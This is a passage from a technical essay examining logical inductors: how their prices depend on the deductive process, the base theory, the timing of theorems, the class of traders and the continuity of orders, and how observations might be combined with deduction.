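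Proof-length valuations avoid this. If H contains the seven axioms, the negation of any of them contradicts H almost immediately and has a value near 0. H can contain all the axioms along with the false digit because it only has to be hard to refute, not consistent. However, these valuations do not obey the addition rule for probabilities.

### What a successful account would have to show

The choice between the $5 and $10 bills is a natural test. Let H be the definitions of the program and its score, together with "the program prints 10". "The score is 0" contradicts H in a few steps, but refuting H requires a long computation of the market's prices, so the value of "the score is 0" is tiny. A rich trader that buys it at 90 cents loses nearly all its money, even though the program prints 5, because bets under a false assumption still pay out. With conditional contracts, the trader would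 have got its money back.

Like Eisenstat's repair, this helps only where a short proof connects the action to its result. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen sketches an inductor whose traders receive a possible action as an input, so that it predicts a separate distribution over worlds for each action. This avoids dividing by a small price, but it does not by itself supply evidence about actions the agent never takes.

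Some philosophers doubt that decisions need counterpossible questions. Functional decision theory, proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, tells an agent to suppose that its decision procedure has a certain output, which may be mathematically impossible. Wolfgang Schwarz points out that they do not explain how to compute probabilities under such a supposition. He asks why the agent should not instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who chooses that option, which is an ordinary possibility. Demski argues in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* that counterfactual expectations should equal conditional ones, because he can construct a Dutch book against any agent for whom they differ. His argument seems weak when the supposition is a false claim about a digit of π that somebody has already computed, since bets conditional on a refuted sentence are void.

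For mathematics itself, a successful account would have to preserve truths that the assumption does not affect. Proof-length valuations do this only when the truths have short proofs. Under the assumption that the 10¹⁰⁰th digit is a 7, they still permit any value for "digit number Ack(10, 10) is even" after the prover has settled that digit, though most people would say that the assumption does not change it. The account would also need answers that do not depend on the choice of proof system, and a theorem that a computable reasoner reaches those answers before it finds the relevant proofs. Provability induction is such a theorem for true sentences, but nobody seems to have proved a counterpart for the consequences of false ones.

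## Dependence on the deductive process and the base theory

The user of a logical inductor must supply a deductive process D, which determines which theory the inductor learns about, when each theorem arrives and how reliable the released sentences are. LIA has no other source of information about mathematics. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine numbering the sentences, so that LIA receives from D only messages such as "number 92,305 or number 19,666 is true" and "number 8,517 is false". LIA learns arithmetic from a program that lists the theorems of Peano arithmetic, and set theory from one that lists the theorems of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory.

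### Which theory D enumerates

An inductor over Peano arithmetic gives "Peano arithmetic is consistent" a limiting price strictly between 0 and 1. ZFC proves the sentence, so an inductor over ZFC gives it a limiting price of 1. (Two inductors over Peano arithmetic may also end at different prices.)

A third theory consists of Peano arithmetic plus the axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, this theory is consistent if Peano arithmetic is, so all the theorems about logical inductors apply to it. But its inductors give the true sentence "Peano arithmetic is consistent" a limiting price of 0.

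| Base theory | Limiting price of "Peano arithmetic is consistent" | Price on day n of "no contradiction within f(n) symbols" |
|---|---|---|
| Peano arithmetic | strictly between 0 and 1 | tends to 1 |
| ZFC | 1 | tends to 1 |
| Peano arithmetic plus "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" | 0 | tends to 1 |

The last column concerns finite searches, and f can be any computable function. Any base theory that can represent computations proves whatever a finite search confirms. An inductor learns by provability induction that no such search will find a contradiction in its own base theory. Garrabrant and colleagues extend this to any other consistent theory whose axioms a program can list, so an inductor over Peano arithmetic learns the same about ZFC.

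An inductor over the third theory thus becomes certain that Peano arithmetic contains a contradiction, but also comes to expect no proof of one within any length that a program can compute. These beliefs are compatible because no finite search can rule out a longer proof.

Garrabrant and colleagues concede that trusting finite searches is unimpressive by itself, since a program could do the same by assuming every theory is consistent until it finds a contradiction. But that program would be wrong about an inconsistent theory until it found the contradiction. For any efficiently computable list of inconsistent theories, a logical inductor's price on day n for "the nth theory is inconsistent" tends to 1, even if the shortest contradictions are enormously long.

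The choice of base theory makes no difference to the limiting price of anything a finite calculation can settle, such as a digit of π. It matters for general claims, such as the claim that some program never halts. A user who started with Peano arithmetic and later wants prices to reflect ZFC can condition on a growing list of ZFC's arithmetical theorems. A program can produce this list efficiently if it repeats old theorems on days when it finds no new ones. By the theorem on conditioning, the result is still a logical inductor, and its price for "Peano arithmetic is consistent" tends to 1.

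### When the theorems arrive

Let D′ be a slowed copy of D that outputs on day n what D output on day log₂ n, rounded down. A sentence that D first outputs on day 20 first appears in D′ on day 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. Both processes eventually output the same sentences, so if D is complete for Γ, D′ is too.

The theorems on convergence, coherence in the limit, provability induction, pseudorandom frequencies and non-dogmatism are stated in terms of the base theory Γ. They assume that the deductive process D is complete for Γ but assume nothing about its speed, so they hold for every inductor over D and every inductor over D′. The speed can, however, change the day N after which prices along a sequence are good.

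An efficient trader can run the proof search itself and prove φ long before the slow process D′ releases it. But the trader can't collect its winnings until the release, because worlds in which φ is false remain plausible until then. This wait delays the point at which LIA must price φ highly. If D releases φ on day 20 and the trader that exploits this is number 100 on LIA's list, LIA has to keep φ above 90 cents from day 106 on. With D′ and a matching trader at the same place on the list, the bound applies only from day 1,048,576.

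In the following example, no sequence of prices is an inductor over both D and D′. Let a₁, a₂, a₃, … be logically independent sentences, and let Γ consist of the axioms not-a₁, not-a₂, not-a₃, …. D releases not-aₙ on day n, and D′ releases it on day 2ⁿ.

Suppose first that aₙ costs 1/n² dollars on day n. A trader that buys one share of aₙ on each day n spends less than $1.65 in total. By day 1,048,576 it owns that many shares, and D′ has refuted only 20 of the sentences. In one plausible world, each of the other 1,048,556 shares is worth $1. The trader's possible gains grow without limit, so it exploits these prices relative to D′.

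Now suppose that aₙ costs 1/n dollars on day n. Relative to D, aₙ is false in every plausible world on day n, so a trader that sells one share of aₙ on each day n keeps the proceeds at no risk. Its profit is about $14.44 by day 1,048,576 and grows without limit, so the trader exploits the prices relative to D.

If the sum P₁(a₁) + P₂(a₂) + P₃(a₃) + … is finite, the buyer exploits the prices relative to D′, and if it is infinite, the seller exploits them relative to D. So no sequence of prices is a logical inductor over both D and D′.

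Even a delay of one day is enough. Suppose another process releases not-aₙ on day n + 1, and both traders deal in 2ⁿ shares on day n instead of one. If the sum of 2ⁿ·Pₙ(aₙ) over all days is infinite, the seller again exploits the prices relative to D. If the sum is finite, the buyer's total spending is bounded, but on each day n the 2ⁿ shares it just bought might all be worth $1, because the process doesn't release not-aₙ until the next day.

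The argument also works for the standard process for Peano arithmetic, which releases on day n every theorem with a proof of at most n characters. Let the kth sentence be "k = k + 1", with the number k written as k successor symbols followed by 0. For some constant c, this sentence has a refutation of at most c·k characters, so the traders can trade it on day c·k, by which time D has refuted it. By that day, the slowed copy has released only theorems with proofs of at most log₂(c·k) characters, which are too short to contain most of the first k sentences.

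Speeding up a deductive process rules out worlds sooner, which removes some of a trader's possible losses and gains. Traders that were too risky can become safe, and traders that exploited the prices can stop doing so. A logical inductor therefore need not remain one when its deductive process is sped up or slowed down.

Averaging the prices of an inductor over D with those of an inductor over D′ would not help, since no prices form a logical inductor over both. *The set of logical inductors is not convex* gives a case where averaging fails even for two inductors over the same process. But if two processes agree from some day on, they have the same inductors, because the earlier days add only finitely many possible values to a trader's record.

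The failure to transfer affects only how prices approach their limits. In the example, prices of 1/n and 1/n² both tend to 0, as provability induction requires, and a user would hardly notice the difference. But the failure shows that the criterion is sensitive to timing details that have nothing to do with good mathematical judgement.

### Whether D is right

Once the deductive process D has released a sentence φ, the definition of exploitation counts only worlds in which φ is true. A trader that buys φ for less than $1 then makes a riskless profit, so the price has to tend to 1. A trader that has found an error in the proof of φ cannot profit from it, because a bet against φ pays in no plausible world. D cannot withdraw φ later, since its sets only grow.

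Suppose D is a shared database of machine-checked proofs, and a bug in the checker lets in "the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is a 7" when the digit is a 3. The inductor treats the sentence as settled. If D later releases enough of the calculation to contradict it, no plausible worlds remain and the criterion stops constraining any price, including the prices of sentences unrelated to π. LIA would then need a new rule, because it uses the plausible world in which a trader can least afford an order to scale that order back, and no such world would exist.

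An error about an independent sentence is harder to detect because it produces no contradiction. If D releases all the theorems of Peano arithmetic and also "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent", the inductor becomes increasingly certain of a false sentence.

Hobson (2023), in *What happens with logical induction when*, suggested that a finite set of programs with infinite money could stand in for the theorem prover. Mark Xu guessed in reply that this was basically right, except that traders have to be continuous. A program could not buy φ at every price below $1, so one would need an infinite family of programs, each pushing the price closer to $1. The comparison is informal, but it explains why the inductor never reduces D's influence on prices. An ordinary trader loses money, and with it influence, when it is wrong, but D has no budget that losses could reduce.

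An inductor's doubts about the consistency of its base theory do not lower the final prices of the sentences that D releases. An inductor over Peano arithmetic might settle on a price of 60 cents for "Peano arithmetic is consistent", yet the price of every theorem of Peano arithmetic still converges to $1.

A cautious user could treat the database as a source of sense data by having D release "the database contains φ" instead of φ. The inductor could then price φ below $1, but no one could learn how reliable the database is until D settled φ some other way.

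### Exploiting the limiting beliefs

Because of this sensitivity to timing, even a logical inductor's limiting beliefs P∞ would not form a logical inductor if they were posted as the prices on every day. These prices are coherent and give every theorem of Γ probability 1. But *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor*, another post by Diffractor, shows that an efficient trader can exploit any prices that never change. For Peano arithmetic, P∞ also fails the requirement that a program generate the prices, because no program can compute it.

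Let b₁, b₂, b₃, … be sentences that Γ doesn't constrain, like the results of unseen coin tosses. The ways of settling them form a tree. Level 1 contains b₁ and not-b₁, level 2 contains the four ways of settling b₁ and b₂, and level m contains 2ᵐ sentences, exactly one of which is true. If the constant prices broke the laws of probability on this tree, a trader could exploit that directly, so we can assume that the prices on each level sum to 1. At least one sentence on level m then costs no more than 2⁻ᵐ dollars.

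The trader lists all the sentences in the tree, level by level. On day n it does two things:

1. It sells everything it holds. Because prices never change, it gets back exactly what it paid.
2. It spends $1 on the nth sentence. If $1 would buy more than 2ⁿ shares, it buys only 2ⁿ, so that a price of zero causes no trouble.

The trader never has more than $1 at risk. On level 20, it finds a sentence that costs at most 1/1,048,576 of a dollar per share, and it buys at least 1,048,576 shares. In a plausible world where that sentence is true, the trader is ahead by at least $1,048,575. The gains grow without bound at higher levels. A single world can provide all of them, because starting at the bottom of the tree and always taking the cheaper branch gives one infinite path along which the price at least halves at every step.

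Diffractor builds a tree of this kind inside Peano arithmetic from statements about consistency. A commenter pointed out that some of the tree's branches are impossible, because the consistency of a stronger theory implies that of a weaker one. The commenter proposed using self-referential sentences instead.

The trader cannot count on selling to a logical inductor at the price it paid. LIA's market maker receives each day's orders before it sets the prices, so it can charge more when the trader buys and pay less when the trader sells. These price movements protect the inductor, and it would lose that protection if it fixed its prices at its final beliefs.

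### Two ways to weaken exploitation

Diffractor concludes that the criterion seems too strong, because it appears to restrict how prices approach their limit rather than the limit itself. Diffractor proposes two weaker definitions of exploitation. Under one, a trader exploits the market only if its gains are unbounded in a set of worlds with positive probability, under some suitable measure. Under the other, it does so only if its value tends to infinity in some world. The trader on the tree fails the second condition, since in any given world it is down $1 on most days and far ahead only occasionally.

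The commenter sketches a trader that defeats the second proposal. The trader looks for sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … such that the conjunction of the first n costs at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, and spends 2⁻ⁿ dollars on that conjunction. If a choice turns out too expensive, the trader sells the affected shares for what it paid and tries another sentence. In total it spends at most $1 and gets at least one share of every conjunction. If all the sentences are true, the value of its holdings tends to infinity.

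The first proposal, taken alone, also fails for some natural measures. The trader on the tree visits every sentence, so on each level it holds the true sentence at some point. Its gains are therefore unbounded in every world where the prices along the true path tend to 0. Prices stay above some positive level along at most countably many paths, so if fair coin tosses decided b₁, b₂, b₃, …, the trader's gains would be unbounded with probability 1.

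Requiring both conditions together does rescue the limiting beliefs, if P∞ itself is the measure. When the prices are always P∞, every trade is fair, so a trader's value, averaged over worlds with the weights P∞, is zero on every day. Suppose that the trader never loses more than b dollars, and that its value tends to infinity in a set of worlds with probability q > 0. On some late enough day its value would exceed 4b/q dollars in worlds with total probability at least q/2. The average would then be at least

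(q/2)·(4b/q) − b = b,

which is more than zero, a contradiction.

The weakened definition would also remove the timing problem in the example of a₁, a₂, a₃, …. In the only world consistent with that theory, every aₙ is false and the buyer never gains. A program could price every aₙ at zero from the first day and pass the test for D, D′ and any other process that is complete for Γ. But it would have learned nothing, because its author wrote the answers into it.

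### One process or every process

Abram Demski, replying to a question about Diffractor's result, distinguished success on one process from success on every process. A *universal* inductor is a rule that turns the sets D₁, …, Dₙ released so far into prices for day n, and its prices meet the criterion whichever process supplies the sets. LIA is universal, since its calculation on day n uses D only up to day n. The program with the answers written into it is not universal, because it would still price a₇ at zero after another process had released a₇. The example of D and D′ does not rule out a universal inductor, since the rule may set different prices for different processes.

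Demski also described unpublished work on a weaker criterion that allows constant prices, and credited Sam Eisenstat with most of the proof. As he remembered it, any rule that meets the weaker criterion for every process also meets the original one for every process, though he warned that the theorem might have needed further technical assumptions. If he remembered correctly, the choice between the two criteria matters only for algorithms tailored to one process, and he regards such tailoring as foreknowledge rather than induction. He called Diffractor's result puzzling but far from damning, and thought the 2016 paper should have focused on meeting the criterion for every process.

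There is some reason to expect such a theorem. On any day, the sets released so far are compatible with many continuations. If a gain is possible under D but later ruled out, it would be real under another process that matches D up to that day and then releases sentences confirming it. A rule that has to do well under both processes cannot safely allow that gain. This is not a proof, because once the processes diverge, the rule may set different prices and the trader may find no further opportunities. Without a published definition of the weaker criterion, nobody else can check the claimed equivalence.

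Universality does not make an inductor any better at rejecting false sentences from its deductive process. The processes on which a universal rule must succeed include one that releases the theorems of Peano arithmetic together with "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". On that process, the rule must drive the price of this false sentence to $1.

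## Dependence on the class of traders

A logical inductor is rational only in the sense that no trader from a chosen class can exploit its prices. In 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues chose the traders that a program can write down in polynomial time, but called this choice "not crucial to the definition". The definition still makes sense with another class, but different reasoners satisfy it, and two of these reasoners can disagree widely about the same sentence on the same day.

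### Changing the time limit

LIA enforces the time limit by pairing every program with every polynomial, such as 5n³ + 2, in its list of traders. On day n, LIA runs a trader's program for the number of steps its polynomial allows. If the program produces an order in that time, LIA uses it. Otherwise, the trader makes no trades that day. Replacing the polynomials with formulas like 5n + 2 admits only linear-time traders, while formulas like 2^(n³) admit exponential-time traders. The rest of the construction and the proof that no trader on the list exploits the prices stay the same, but each trader's weight and place on the list change.

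The theorems about logical inductors are more sensitive, because each proof needs a particular trader to be in the class. Garrabrant and colleagues' proof that limiting beliefs are coherent uses traders that need only about log n steps to write their orders. Their trader for non-dogmatism needs about n³ log n steps, and the one for pseudorandom frequencies may take about n² steps per earlier bet to check whether the deductive process D has settled it. A linear-time class leaves out both, so those proofs would need quicker traders. Garrabrant and colleagues accept that a market built from linear-time traders would lack some of the usual properties. They chose polynomial time partly because polynomial-time routines are easy to combine. For example, running an n² routine n times takes n³ steps, which is still polynomial.

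A larger class of traders makes the criterion stricter. Every polynomial-time trader is also an exponential-time trader, so an inductor that no exponential-time trader can exploit (an exponential inductor) is also a polynomial inductor, but the reverse need not hold. A larger class still does not guarantee reasonable prices on any given day, because setting every price to 0 on day 23 gives each trader only a finite gain, however long the trader computes.

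### Digits that only slower traders can predict

Let φₙ be the sentence "the 2ⁿ-th binary digit of π is a 1". Oesterheld uses these digits as an example, and in 2023 knew of no result on whether anyone can guess the N-th digit better than chance in fewer than about N steps. On day 50, the sentence is about digit 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. An exponential-time trader can calculate that digit, but a trader limited to n³ steps has only 125,000 steps.

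Suppose the digits look random to every polynomial-time rule. A polynomial inductor's price for φₙ on day n then tends to 50 cents, by the theorem on pseudorandom frequencies. In an exponential inductor, some trader calculates the digit, buys whichever of φₙ and not-φₙ is true if it costs less than 99 cents, and waits for D to confirm the purchase. For large n, the exponential inductor must therefore price φₙ at 99 cents or more on day n when the digit is a 1, while the polynomial inductor prices it at about 50 cents.

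The theorem requires the digits to look random even to rules that use the inductor's own prices. The exponential inductor is also a polynomial inductor, but its prices reveal the digits. A rule that weights each φₙ by its price would pick out the true sentences, so the theorem does not apply. The polynomial criterion therefore sets only a minimum on what an inductor learns. In LIA with polynomial-time traders and the standard deductive process, there is no obvious way for the digits to affect the prices early, so they are not expected to, but this has not been proved.

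### An exponential inductor inside a polynomial one

Scott Garrabrant proved that every polynomial inductor contains an exponential one. Let P be a polynomial inductor over D, and keep only its prices on days of the form m = 2^(2ⁿ):

Qₙ = Pₘ and Eₙ = Dₘ, where m = 2^(2ⁿ).

Then Q is an exponential inductor over the deductive process E.

For the proof, suppose an exponential-time trader T exploits Q relative to E. Let a second trader, T′, trade against P by placing T's nth order on day m = 2^(2ⁿ) and doing nothing on other days. Computing that order takes at most c·2^(nᶜ) steps for some constant c. For large enough n, 2ⁿ exceeds nᶜ, so this is less than c·m steps, which is within polynomial time on day m. T′ buys the same shares as T at the same prices. Between its trading days, its holdings don't change and no new worlds become plausible, so its possible gains are the same as T's. T′ therefore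 exploits P, which no polynomial-time trader can do.

The first five days of this form are 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and 4,294,967,296. A user therefore has to run the polynomial inductor for about 4.3 billion days to get the exponential inductor's prices for day 5. Part of the delay comes from a broad definition of exponential time. If traders may take only 2^(cn) steps, the days 2ⁿ are enough, because 2^(cn) equals (2ⁿ)ᶜ. Day 5 of the exponential inductor is then day 32 of the polynomial inductor.

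The converse of the theorem is false. Q does not depend on P's prices between the sampled days, such as those on day 5 billion, so P's prices could fluctuate wildly on those days and never converge, even if Q is an exponential inductor.

The choice of class still matters even though a polynomial inductor eventually reaches the other inductor's beliefs, because it can do so by waiting until the questions are easy. For example, the sentence φ₅ is about the 32nd binary digit of π, which any polynomial-time trader has ample time to calculate by day 4.3 billion. In general, the digit Q is dealing with on day m is only digit number log₂ m.

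The choice of class becomes a choice of how many of P's days count as one day. Counting days this way also speeds up the deductive process. If D is the standard process, the faster process E has, by day 5, a set E₅ containing every theorem with a proof of up to 4.3 billion characters. The theorem does not provide an exponential inductor over D itself, because an inductor over one process need not be an inductor over a slower copy. A user who wants one has to build it, for instance by running LIA with exponential-time traders.

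### Why orders must be continuous

Traders' bets must also vary continuously with prices, or no logical inductor would exist. A technique of Gödel's makes it possible to write a self-referential sentence χₙ in arithmetic: "the price of χₙ on day n is below 50 cents". Without the continuity restriction, a trader could buy one share of χₙ when its price is below 50 cents and switch abruptly to selling one at 50 cents or above, which would earn it at least 50 cents whatever the price.

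This abrupt trader waits for D to settle each bet before making another, so it never has more than 50 cents at risk. It therefore exploits every possible sequence of prices. It also needs very little computing time, so a stricter time limit would not exclude it.

A continuous trader has to change its order gradually as the price changes. One such trader buys 1,000 × (0.5 − price) shares, up to one share. It buys a full share at 49.9 cents, a tenth of a share at 49.99 cents and nothing at 50 cents. Other traders make the change steeper from day to day, which forces the price ever closer to 50 cents.

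Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every logical inductor's price for χₙ on day n tends to 50 cents, provided the base theory can represent computations. The same holds for other thresholds. For example, prices for sentences of the form "my price today is below 80 cents" tend to 80 cents, and the proportion of these sentences that are true comes arbitrarily close to 80% infinitely often. The price is so near the threshold that no efficient trader can profit by guessing which side it will fall on.

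Garrabrant and colleagues also suggest replacements for continuous formulas. For example, a trader could name a set of orders that it would accept at each price. At exactly 50 cents, the abrupt trader would then accept anything from selling one share to buying one, and the market maker could choose no trade.

Another suggestion is to hide the prices and show traders random yes-or-no answers instead, with the probability of "yes" equal to the price. At price p, a trader that buys a share of χₙ after a "no" and sells one after a "yes" orders (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p shares on average. This average changes smoothly with the price and passes through zero at 50 cents, even though the trader's rule switches abruptly between buying and selling.

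### Why the inductor must be slower than its traders

Continuity does not stop a trader that can calculate the price of χₙ in advance. This trader's order for day n is either "buy one share" or "sell one share", whatever the prices are. The order is constant, and therefore continuous, and it earns at least 50 cents, as the abrupt trader's did. If a program could compute the price of χₙ on day n in polynomial time, an efficient trader could exploit the inductor this way. So no polynomial inductor over a theory like Peano arithmetic can run in polynomial time.

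The argument also applies to exponential time, and it rules out the most ambitious class, all computable traders. An inductor's prices must be computable, so some computable trader can always compute them in advance.

The sentences χₙ also make inductors disagree, with no assumption about π. Let P be a polynomial inductor, let χₙ refer to P's prices, and suppose that calculating the price of χₙ on day n takes f(n) steps, where f(n) is at least n. Let R be the prices LIA produces when its traders may take any time polynomial in f(n). Some of these traders calculate whether χₙ is true, so for large n, R prices it near $1 if it is true and near 0 if it is false, while P prices it near 50 cents. Both are polynomial inductors over the same deductive process. R also prices its own self-referential sentences near 50 cents, and a still slower inductor would price those correctly.

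### Markets built to defeat a single trader

A recent result about financial markets sounds closely related. In *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading*, Svozil (2026) proves that no computable trading rule profits on every possible price path. Given a trader's program, Svozil constructs a path on which the price falls whenever the trader holds shares and rises whenever it has sold borrowed shares. If the trader has no position, the price still moves, but the trader neither gains nor loses.

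For example, suppose the price starts at $100 and changes by 10% at each step. A trader that holds one share loses $10 when the price drops to $90. If it then sells that share and also sells one borrowed share, it loses another $9 when the price rises to $99. If it then closes its position and stops trading, its loss stays at $19 as the price rises to $108.90.

Svozil's setting differs from logical induction in several ways:

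| | Svozil's market | Logical inductor |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | One asset, whose price may follow any path | Shares in every sentence, worth $1 or nothing depending on its truth |
| Order of choice | Someone fixes the trader, then builds a price path to defeat it | One sequence of prices has to withstand every trader in the class |
| Orders | An exact number of shares, fixed before the next price appears | A continuous formula in the same day's prices |
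| Time limit on traders | None, as long as the program always finishes | Polynomial in the day number |
| Success for a trader | A profit by a fixed date on every path | Unlimited possible gains with bounded possible losses |

The most important difference is that Svozil chooses the path after the trader, so the path defeats that one trader, and another may do very well on it. The proof needs no continuity, because the market moves only after the trader has committed to a position. When both sides have to respond perfectly to each other's current move, Svozil finds that their requirements conflict, because the trader has to match the market's direction and the market has to oppose the trader's. The abrupt trader and the sentence χₙ conflict in the same way.

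Svozil also proves a converse. If a program generates a path on which the price always changes, a trader can run that program in advance and profit at every step. This agrees with the finding that no computable prices withstand all computable traders. It doesn't undermine LIA, because LIA has to withstand only traders that lack the time to run it.

### Is the dependence a defect?

One reason to call this dependence a defect is that polynomial time is a poor guide to running time in practice. The class includes a trader that takes n¹⁰ steps and excludes one that takes 2^(n/100) steps. On day 1,000, the first takes 10³⁰ steps and the second takes 1,024. The excluded trader remains faster until about day 13,700.

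The class of traders is also poorly matched to the amount of computation LIA itself does. With only 50 sentences to price, LIA may already search through about 10¹⁰⁰ lists of prices. Calculating binary digit number 2⁵⁰ of π takes a tiny fraction of that work, yet LIA with polynomial-time traders may still price the digit at 50 cents on day 50. A reasoner can therefore meet the criterion while ignoring facts it could easily have worked out.

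*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of research directions, criticizes the theory on related grounds for setting no upper bounds on what a bounded reasoner can do and giving no effective estimates of how much computation various tasks require. The inductors P and R illustrate the missing upper bound, since both meet the polynomial criterion but one encodes far more knowledge than the other.

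The defence is that every bounded reasoner has opponents that can outthink it. No computable reasoner could meet a standard that counted all computable traders, so any achievable standard of this kind has to leave some of them out.

Oesterheld makes this relativity explicit in a theory of rational choice. An agent is rational relative to a set of hypotheses, such as all three-layer neural networks or all programs of up to eight megabytes. Bayesian learning depends on a similar choice, because a Bayesian considers only hypotheses with nonzero prior probability. Oesterheld also argues that no theory could specify how an agent should best use, say, ten hours on a particular computer for any given problem.

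Mathematical definitions of randomness also depend on a class of bettors. As Svozil explains, an infinite sequence of bits is computably random if no computable betting strategy with limited credit can win an unlimited amount on it. Martin-Löf randomness is stricter because it also considers strategies whose winnings a program can only approximate from below. Some sequences meet the first definition but not the second, and mathematicians use both.

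These arguments justify choosing some class of traders, but they give little reason to choose polynomial-time traders in particular, and they do not answer the complaint about missing estimates. The theory starts with a class of traders and constructs an inductor that they cannot exploit, however much computing time that takes. A user with a particular computer needs to start with the available time and find the strongest class of traders that an inductor could withstand within it. Oesterheld's argument rules out a single method that is best for every problem, but it allows this narrower result, which the 2016 theory does not provide.

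## Combining logical reasoning with observation

Most reasoners observe the world as well as doing mathematics, and many of their questions involve both. "Logical Induction" (Garrabrant et al.) proves two theorems about predicting observations, but both concern a reasoner that finishes all its thinking before it observes anything.

### Predicting bits that no axiom mentions

Suppose the language contains infinitely many new symbols b₁, b₂, b₃, …, about which Γ has no axioms. Let bₙ mean "the nth bit of the data is a 1", and let P∞(011) be the limiting price of "not-b₁ and b₂ and b₃". P∞ then gives a probability to every finite string of bits, and Garrabrant and colleagues compare these probabilities with those of Solomonoff induction.

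Solomonoff induction relies on a *universal semimeasure*. A semimeasure m gives every finite string σ a number between 0 and 1, such that

m(σ) ≥ m(σ0) + m(σ1),

where σ0 and σ1 are σ followed by a 0 or a 1. For an ordinary probability distribution the two sides are equal. A semimeasure may lose some probability along the way, because the program that prints the bits may get stuck after σ. A universal semimeasure M is one that a program can approximate from below, by ever higher estimates, and that *dominates* every other semimeasure of this kind. This means that for each such m there is a constant c > 0 with M(σ) ≥ c·m(σ) for every string σ.

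The first theorem is that the limiting beliefs of every logical inductor dominate M. For some constant C > 0 and every σ,

P∞(σ) ≥ C·M(σ).

If some program generates the data, P∞ gives the next bit a probability of one half or less only finitely many times, as Solomonoff induction does.

The proof uses a family of traders, numbered k = 1, 2, 3, …, that spend at most $1 each. Trader 9, for example, computes rising estimates of M(σ) and buys shares in "the data begin with σ" when they cost less than a twentieth of the estimate. Each dollar it spends buys shares worth at least $20 on average, with the possible streams weighted by M. If no constant C worked, the trader would find enough such shares to own $10 worth on average. On some stream the shares must pay at least that average, and that stream remains plausible forever because Γ has no axioms about the bits. Trader k can therefore gain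 k dollars. Running traders 4, 16, 64, … at a half, a quarter, an eighth, … of their size risks $1 in all for possible gains of about 2, 4, 8, … dollars, which exploits the prices.

The second theorem is that M does not dominate P∞. The proof uses a numbering of all computer programs and the set of bit streams whose ith bit is 1 if program i halts with output 1, 0 if it halts with output 0, and either value otherwise. No program can generate any of these streams. But a program can list the constraints on their bits, and the constraints are consistent, so P∞ gives the set positive probability by uniform non-dogmatism.

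M gives zero probability to the set of streams that satisfy every constraint. Suppose it gave them a total probability of r > 0. Then some finite set of prefixes would cover all these streams and have a total probability of at most 1.2r under M. To choose the nth bit, a program could run the estimates of M on extensions of those prefixes until they totalled 0.8r, then print whichever nth bit had the larger share, which would be at least 0.4r. If that bit broke a constraint, the streams that satisfy every constraint would all have the other nth bit, so their total probability would be at most 1.2r − 0.4r = 0.8r, which is less than r. The program's bits would therefore satisfy every constraint, which contradicts the fact that no program can generate such a stream.

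The same difference appears with the consistent completions of Peano arithmetic, to which M also gives a total probability of 0. Garrabrant and colleagues explain that this is why nobody can get sensible beliefs about arithmetic by encoding its sentences as bits and conditioning Solomonoff's predictor on more axioms each day. The probability of the axioms so far would approach 0, and the conditional probabilities might not be well-behaved.

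Both theorems concern P∞, which no program can compute, and bits that D never reveals. For a working reasoner, Garrabrant and colleagues offer only a suggestion, which they leave to future work to develop. Their framework needs atomic sentences, the words "and", "or" and "not", and a process that asserts sentences over time. Some of the atomic sentences could represent bits in a webcam image and others could be sentences of mathematics, so that one inductor would learn about both.

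### Adding observations to the deductive process

The direct way to attach a camera to a logical inductor is to let Dₙ contain the bits the camera has shown by day n as well as the theorems. D releases b₇ if bit 7 was a 1 and not-b₇ if it was a 0.

The definition of a deductive process requires some program to generate D, but nobody has to know the program. A camera pointed at a scene that a computer could in principle simulate meets this requirement, so all the theorems apply. If a lamp in the scene is lit every seventh day, a program can efficiently list the sentences "the lamp is lit on day 7k", and each is a theorem of Γ together with the observations. By provability induction, their prices tend to $1 before the camera confirms them.

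Garrabrant and colleagues require that a program be able to list the axioms of Γ. They say in a footnote that this rules out axioms chosen by tossing coins, so a camera pointed at coin tosses could not supply the axioms. They add that one could build an inductor that receives one random bit a day, but they leave this outside the scope of their paper.

Much of the theory would still hold after this change. LIA's calculation on day n uses only the finite set Dₙ, so it can run even if a camera supplies some of the sentences, and the argument that no trader on its list exploits the prices doesn't depend on where Dₙ came from. The traders that enforce convergence and non-dogmatism use only prices. The traders that enforce coherence wait until D has released a particular sentence, but for any one sentence that day is a single number, which a programmer could write into the trader as a constant.

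The proof of the theorem about pseudorandom frequencies fails as written. Its trader bets on an endless sequence of sentences and keeps at most one share's worth of bets undecided, so it must check which of its earlier bets D has settled. It does this by running the program that generates D, but no such program exists for coin tosses. Garrabrant and colleagues derive provability induction from this theorem, so that proof fails too.

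A known schedule of observations repairs the proof in simple cases. If the camera always shows bit n by day n + 1, the trader can treat a bet on bit n as settled from that day, without knowing the bit's value. The schedule is not enough for a bet on "bit n is a 0 or program n halts", because the trader has to see the bit to know whether the bet is settled. A 0 settles it at once, but a 1 leaves the trader's money tied up until program n halts, which may never happen.

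It would be simpler to let traders read Dₙ. Under the 2016 definition, a trader's only inputs are the day number and the prices, so when the camera shows the result of a coin toss, the traders may not have the information they need to buy or sell correctly. The theorems guarantee that the price of each bit eventually converges to the observed value, but not that it is close by the day after the observation. If traders could read Dₙ, one of them could buy whatever the camera had just shown, which would force the price toward the observed value. The rules that test for pseudorandomness would also have to read Dₙ, and a fair coin would still pass the test with probability 1, since Dₙ contains nothing about toss n. "Logical Induction" does not work out this version.

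### Conditioning on observations

The other way is to keep D unchanged and use prices conditional on everything the camera has shown. This resembles ordinary Bayesian updating, but the theorem on closure under conditioning may not justify it. The theorem covers only a list of conditions that a program can write down in time polynomial in the day number, and a record of observations may not be such a list.

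The proof needs this assumption because it relies on a trader that buys conditional contracts. The trader's order for day n must state the condition, which here is the whole record of observations. No program can state the results of a hundred coin tosses that have not happened yet, and the trader has no other access to them.

Coin tosses also undermine the other half of the proof, which uses uniform non-dogmatism to keep the price of the condition above some positive level. No program can enumerate the tosses, so that guarantee does not apply, and for a fair coin the limiting price of the record tends to 0 with probability 1 as the record grows. The conditional prices then have a tiny denominator, which magnifies pricing errors. Any particular record of a hundred tosses has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹, and a single frame from a cheap webcam contains far more than a hundred bits of noise.

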